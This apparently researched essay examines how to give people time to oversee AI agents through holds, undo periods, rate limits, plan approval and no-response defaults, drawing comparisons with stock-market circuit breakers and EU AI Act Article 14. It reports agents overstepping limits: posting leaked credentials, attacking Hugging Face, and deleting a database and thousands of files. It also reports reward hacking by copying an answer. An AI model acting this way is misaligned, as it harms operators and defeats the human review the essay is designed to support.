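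In a laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, one task was to classify when a walking fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, would first glance at a graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something has already gone wrong, and there is no point in classifying anything. The check takes seconds, but it has to come before the later steps. An agent that runs straight from the video data to the finished labels leaves no natural point for a person to make it.

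A person would still miss some faults at that glance. Ryo also described an error that can occur when data passes between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label ends up one video frame off, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. Bringing back a person's check at each handover therefore helps only if that person knows what to look for.

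Agents can also pass results to other agents. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where agents in later test runs could pick them up. An overseer who examined only one of those later runs would have seen an agent that already had the credentials and nothing to explain where they came from. Stopping the first agent after it posted the credentials would not have removed them from the board.

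AI training is also automated, and it can turn one unreviewed action into a habit. A program scores the agent's actions, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Axios reports that OpenAI found runs in which agents received positive scores for using methods nobody intended. In one run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to access the original, copied the answer and earned the reward for completing the task.

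A person reading that run would have seen the cheating, but the scoring program checked the result and passed it on to the next stage of training. OpenAI says the agents that set up the new message board on 8 July were trained while the earlier board and the unintended route to the internet were available. That does not prove that the training caused the attack, and OpenAI names other contributing factors, such as tasks that were impossible to complete as set. If the training did contribute, the last good opportunity to intervene came during training, weeks before the first action against Hugging Face.

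## How can people be given more time, and what does it cost?

A carmaker cannot let a driver pause the car to decide how to avoid a stationary lorry. Even hard braking takes several seconds to stop a car from motorway speed, and the car keeps using up road while the driver thinks. An AI agent can usually pause between steps until a person lets it continue, so the length of the review window is largely a design choice. For example, a firm can make its agent wait a day before deleting a database.

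*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) treats such pauses as a standard part of software built around agents. Its design includes checkpoints where the software stops until a person gives permission or answers a question. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international report on AI safety research and the management of agents, goes further. It calls for people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, with controls that the agent cannot tamper with.

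Pausing the agent gives people more time, but the situation can get worse while it waits. Prices change, customers grow impatient and an intruder keeps working.

### Holding an action or making it reversible

A hold delays an action after an agent requests it. For example, when an agent tries to pay an invoice, the payment system can record the request and send the money 24 hours later. A person then has a day to cancel the payment. The hold helps only if someone learns of the request during that day.

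Holding every action for approval would bring an agent to a standstill, so firms have to choose which ones to hold. Singapore's guidance on agents, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits the user has set.

An undo period instead gives people time after an agent acts. Bengio and colleagues describe a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them as one unit. This is also faster, since reversing 300 steps one by one in the right order could take hours. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for reversing its effects. PocketOS, for example, could not restore its own database because the surviving backups were on Railway's systems.

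Undo mostly requires extra storage. A firm that deletes 100 gigabytes a day needs 200 gigabytes to keep everything for 48 hours and three terabytes to keep it for 30 days. The firm also keeps personal data longer after customers think it has been deleted. Undo does not work for messages, which need to be held before they are sent.

### Slowing the spread of harm

Staged release limits the harm a fault does before people find it. Suppose the firm with the billing software sends the new bills to 1 percent of its 20,000 customers and waits a day before sending the rest. If the new code gets everyone's tax wrong, 200 customers will receive a bad bill and somebody will probably complain. But if the fault affects one customer in a thousand, the first 200 have only about an 18 percent chance of including anyone affected. A larger first group would reveal more faults but also expose more customers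 to them.

A rate limit gives people more time by slowing the agent down. At one deletion a second, the Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds would have taken more than 13 hours, and a person who stopped it after ten minutes would have lost 600 files. A legitimate clean-up of that size would take just as long unless someone lifted the limit, and people who often lift a limit may end up leaving it off. Rate limits don't help against a single destructive request like the one at PocketOS.

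Reid and colleagues recommend matching the agents' pace to their reviewers' capacity, so that a backlog slows the agents rather than rushing the reviewers. The organisation sets a maximum review load for each reviewer, and when requests exceed it, the system adds delay, pauses low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers.

### Asking people fewer questions

The reviewer who faced 1,000 requests an hour had 3.6 seconds for each. If automatic rules settle 960 of them, the reviewer has 90 seconds for each of the other 40. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to such rules and sending people any that are irreversible, novel, high-impact or directed outside the organisation. This depends on the rules sorting requests correctly, because nobody reads the 960. If one in a thousand of those is harmful, an average of almost one harmful action an hour goes through.

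Grouping requests saves more time. If the 40 requests belong to ten tasks and the reviewer judges each task as a whole, she has six minutes per task. This works only when one check can cover the whole group, as with 200 file renames that all follow the same rule. Fifty insurance claims from 50 patients share no such rule, so signing them as a batch saves time only because the reviewer doesn't read them.

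People can review a plan before the agent starts, and one page can describe hundreds of steps. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of approving each of an agent's plans, instead of approving the agent once for everything it might do. Claude Code's users seem to judge plans more actively than single commands, since they reject far more of them.

Agents can depart from their plans. Passi and Singh note that an agent's steps can change quickly as it meets errors and fills gaps. PocketOS's agent, which deleted a live database, began with a routine job on a test copy, and a plan written at that point would probably not have mentioned the deletion. The software therefore has to enforce the plan by permitting only the actions it lists and sending the agent back to the reviewer for anything else. Reid and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's authority again at each sensitive action,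 particularly after a delay, when an earlier approval may no longer make sense.

### Checks that stop an action until a person looks

An automatic check compares each action with rules such as "no payment above $10,000" and blocks any action that breaks them until a person decides whether to allow it. As with a takeover request, the person doesn't have to notice the problem, but the check cannot alert anyone to a danger that its rules don't describe.

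The response can be milder than a full stop. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework that starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down only in critical cases. The mild steps do little harm when the alarm is false, so a firm can trigger them on weaker evidence. Reid and colleagues add that a shutdown has to reach any agents that the first one started, because these may otherwise keep running with nobody in charge.

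### What happens when nobody answers?

A Level 3 car that gets no response to a takeover request slows down and stops in its lane. Approval systems for AI agents also need a rule for when nobody responds. They can wait indefinitely, cancel the request or let the agent proceed.

Suppose the agent submits its faulty change to the billing software at four o'clock on a Friday, just after the engineer has left for a week's holiday with nobody covering for her. If the firm gives her 72 hours to object and then releases the change, the faulty code goes live on Monday afternoon without anyone having read it. If the firm instead cancels the request after ten minutes without her approval, the old software keeps running and the agent has to resubmit it.

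The length of the window would matter if the engineer were at her desk, because ten minutes is too short to read a large change. If good changes kept lapsing for that reason, the firm would probably lengthen the window or, worse, let changes through by default.

| Default | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Actions that lose little by being late | A backlog, and a late yes to a request that is out of date |
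| Cancel | Actions that the agent can request again | Useful work is lost or repeated |
| Proceed | Reversible actions with small effects | Harm that nobody reviewed |
| Move to a safe state first, then wait | Jobs that are dangerous to leave half done | Someone has to design the safe state in advance |

The last row matters because stopping is not always safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave them split between two databases, much as a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. A better default would be to finish the current record, restore the old database as the working copy and then wait.

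According to Bengio and colleagues, approval systems from OpenAI, Amazon and LangChain all let an agent resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. If no one responds, the agent stays paused, at least for actions that the user still requires it to get approved.

### Trading halts

For decades, stock exchanges have built pauses into fast trading. *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the current American rules for halting the whole market. These "circuit breakers" depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

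| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

The SEC's website for investors describes a faster rule for individual stocks. Each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

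The market-wide halts used to be much longer. The first rules, adopted in 1988 after the 1987 crash, stopped trading for one or two hours. The exchanges cut this to 30 or 60 minutes in 1996, and to the present 15 minutes in 2012 as part of changes meant to suit high-speed electronic trading. The first halt came in October 1997, after the market fell 4.5 percent. It lasted half an hour, and the market then fell to the next threshold.

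#### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, the market fell 9 percent, less than the 10 percent then needed to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. One automated program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500, worth $1.9 billion. A separate mechanism at the exchange that trades the E-Mini then paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., according to the official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. Slides from the SEC (2010) also date the rebound from this pause.

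CME Group (2010), which runs that exchange and had an interest in the pause looking useful, said that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. Drivers in Gold's simulator made poor decisions with a time budget of five seconds, and few traders are likely to have worked out what was going on in the same time. Much of the response probably came from other programs, or from people who were already watching. The pause may have helped by letting buyers' orders catch up with sellers' orders, without giving anybody much time to think. This is also only one event, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

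#### The halts of March 2020

The circuit breaker with the present thresholds has triggered on four days, all in March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

Each halt gave people 15 minutes. On each day, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the halt began, so they were already talking when trading stopped, and kept the call open until all shares were trading again. The markets cancelled about 5,000 options trades that were made after the halts had started.

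It is less clear whether the halts calmed anyone. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that they appear to have reduced volatility without doing harm. The group was made up of the exchanges themselves, with advisers from large trading and investment firms. The SEC agreed that the halts did no apparent harm but found the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices also normally become steadier as the morning goes on. In some shares, they swung more after the halt.

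*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that, on the same four days, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading reopened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, which the study takes as a sign that the halts help to stabilise the market.

A halt can also change what people do before it begins. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to show that volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They call this the "magnet effect" and find support for it in trading data. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that the Chinese halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.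 An advisory group to the SEC cited Chinese evidence that traders rushed to sell before trading halted, and suggested raising the American threshold from 7 to 10 percent. The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect in March 2020. On 11 March, for example, the index fell 6.07 percent but did not reach the 7 percent threshold.

Software firms could also see a magnet effect. If a firm stops accepting changes at 5:00 p.m. on Fridays, its staff may push through their agents' unfinished work at 4:30.

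### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Bengio and colleagues quote its requirement that the overseer be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under the Act, this procedure should stop the system in a safe state, which is close to what UN Regulation 157 requires of a Level 3 car. The Act also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

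Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no review time and no general rule for what the system does if nobody responds. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act doesn't specify how long they should spend. By contrast, UN Regulation 157 normally gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts to stop.

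A single minimum review time would be hard to set for uses as different as border checks and hiring, and the Act instead asks for oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A court might still find that a one- or two-second review is not effective oversight. Bengio and colleagues discuss the Act alongside Chinese guidance, which asks for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", and Singapore's rules on approval. They mention no minimum review time in any of the three.

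The duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that edits billing software would probably not count as high-risk, so the firm would still decide whether it has to wait for anyone.

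### Objections to making agents wait

Firms buy agents to get work done faster, and pauses for review reduce that gain. SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), by the analyst Jason Bloomberg, lists review delays, multiple approvals and rate limits among the usual remedies. He objects that these may slow agents down when the business wants them to go faster. Where governance limits agents that the business wants to make more powerful, he predicts that "the business will win and governance will suffer". Passi and Singh defend deliberate friction, but they too accept that agents lose much of their value if users have to review every action.

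The loss depends on where the waits fall. A job with ten approvals, each taking half an hour to arrive, is five hours late. With one approval at the end it is half an hour late, and the agent can do something else in the meantime. A hold is worth having when:

cost of waiting and reviewing < P(action is harmful) × P(reviewer catches it) × harm avoided

Suppose each hold costs $20, one action in 2,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. One hold in 4,000 then prevents harm, so holding an action is worth the cost only if the harm would exceed $80,000. By that measure, ordinary file edits should not be held, but holding the deletion of a customer database may well be justified.

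Competition makes waiting harder to sustain. A trading halt stops every American exchange at once, so traders lose nothing to rivals there by obeying it. But when a firm holds back its own agents for review, a competitor that skips the review can release the same feature first. This matters little when a day is short compared with the whole project, as with Lee's factory. It matters much more in businesses that lose customers by being an hour late, where only a rule that binds everyone would help. Article 14 binds everyone who sells high-risk systems in the EU, but it doesn't require anyone to wait.

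Defenders against a cyberattack sometimes cannot wait for a person's approval. At Hugging Face, a person who had to approve each defensive step would probably have been too late to stop the three-minute break-in of 11 July. But most of the urgent steps are reversible. Software can block a connection or suspend a password immediately, and a person can decide within the hour whether to restore it. Wiping the affected machine can wait, because disconnecting it has already contained the attack. However, false alarms lock out real customers, and an attacker who learns the rule could trigger it on purpose.

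The hardest objection to answer is that holds turn into a formality. A 24-hour hold looks generous in a policy document even if the reviewer clicks "yes" after two seconds. Passi and Singh warn that a pause button does little for people who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers at Google DeepMind who expect attackers to add to the problem by trying to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

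Reid and colleagues propose that a firm test for this by mixing known-bad requests in with the real ones. The firm then compares the share its reviewers catch with the share people catch when they have enough time and resources. If reviewers catch 30 percent at their normal pace and 90 percent without time pressure, they need fewer requests or more time for each. If they catch 30 percent either way, more time won't help, and they need better information or training.

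The test takes time because a small number of planted requests gives only a rough estimate. If a firm plants 20 bad requests and reviewers catch 12, the measured catch rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. The planted requests also cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already thought of.
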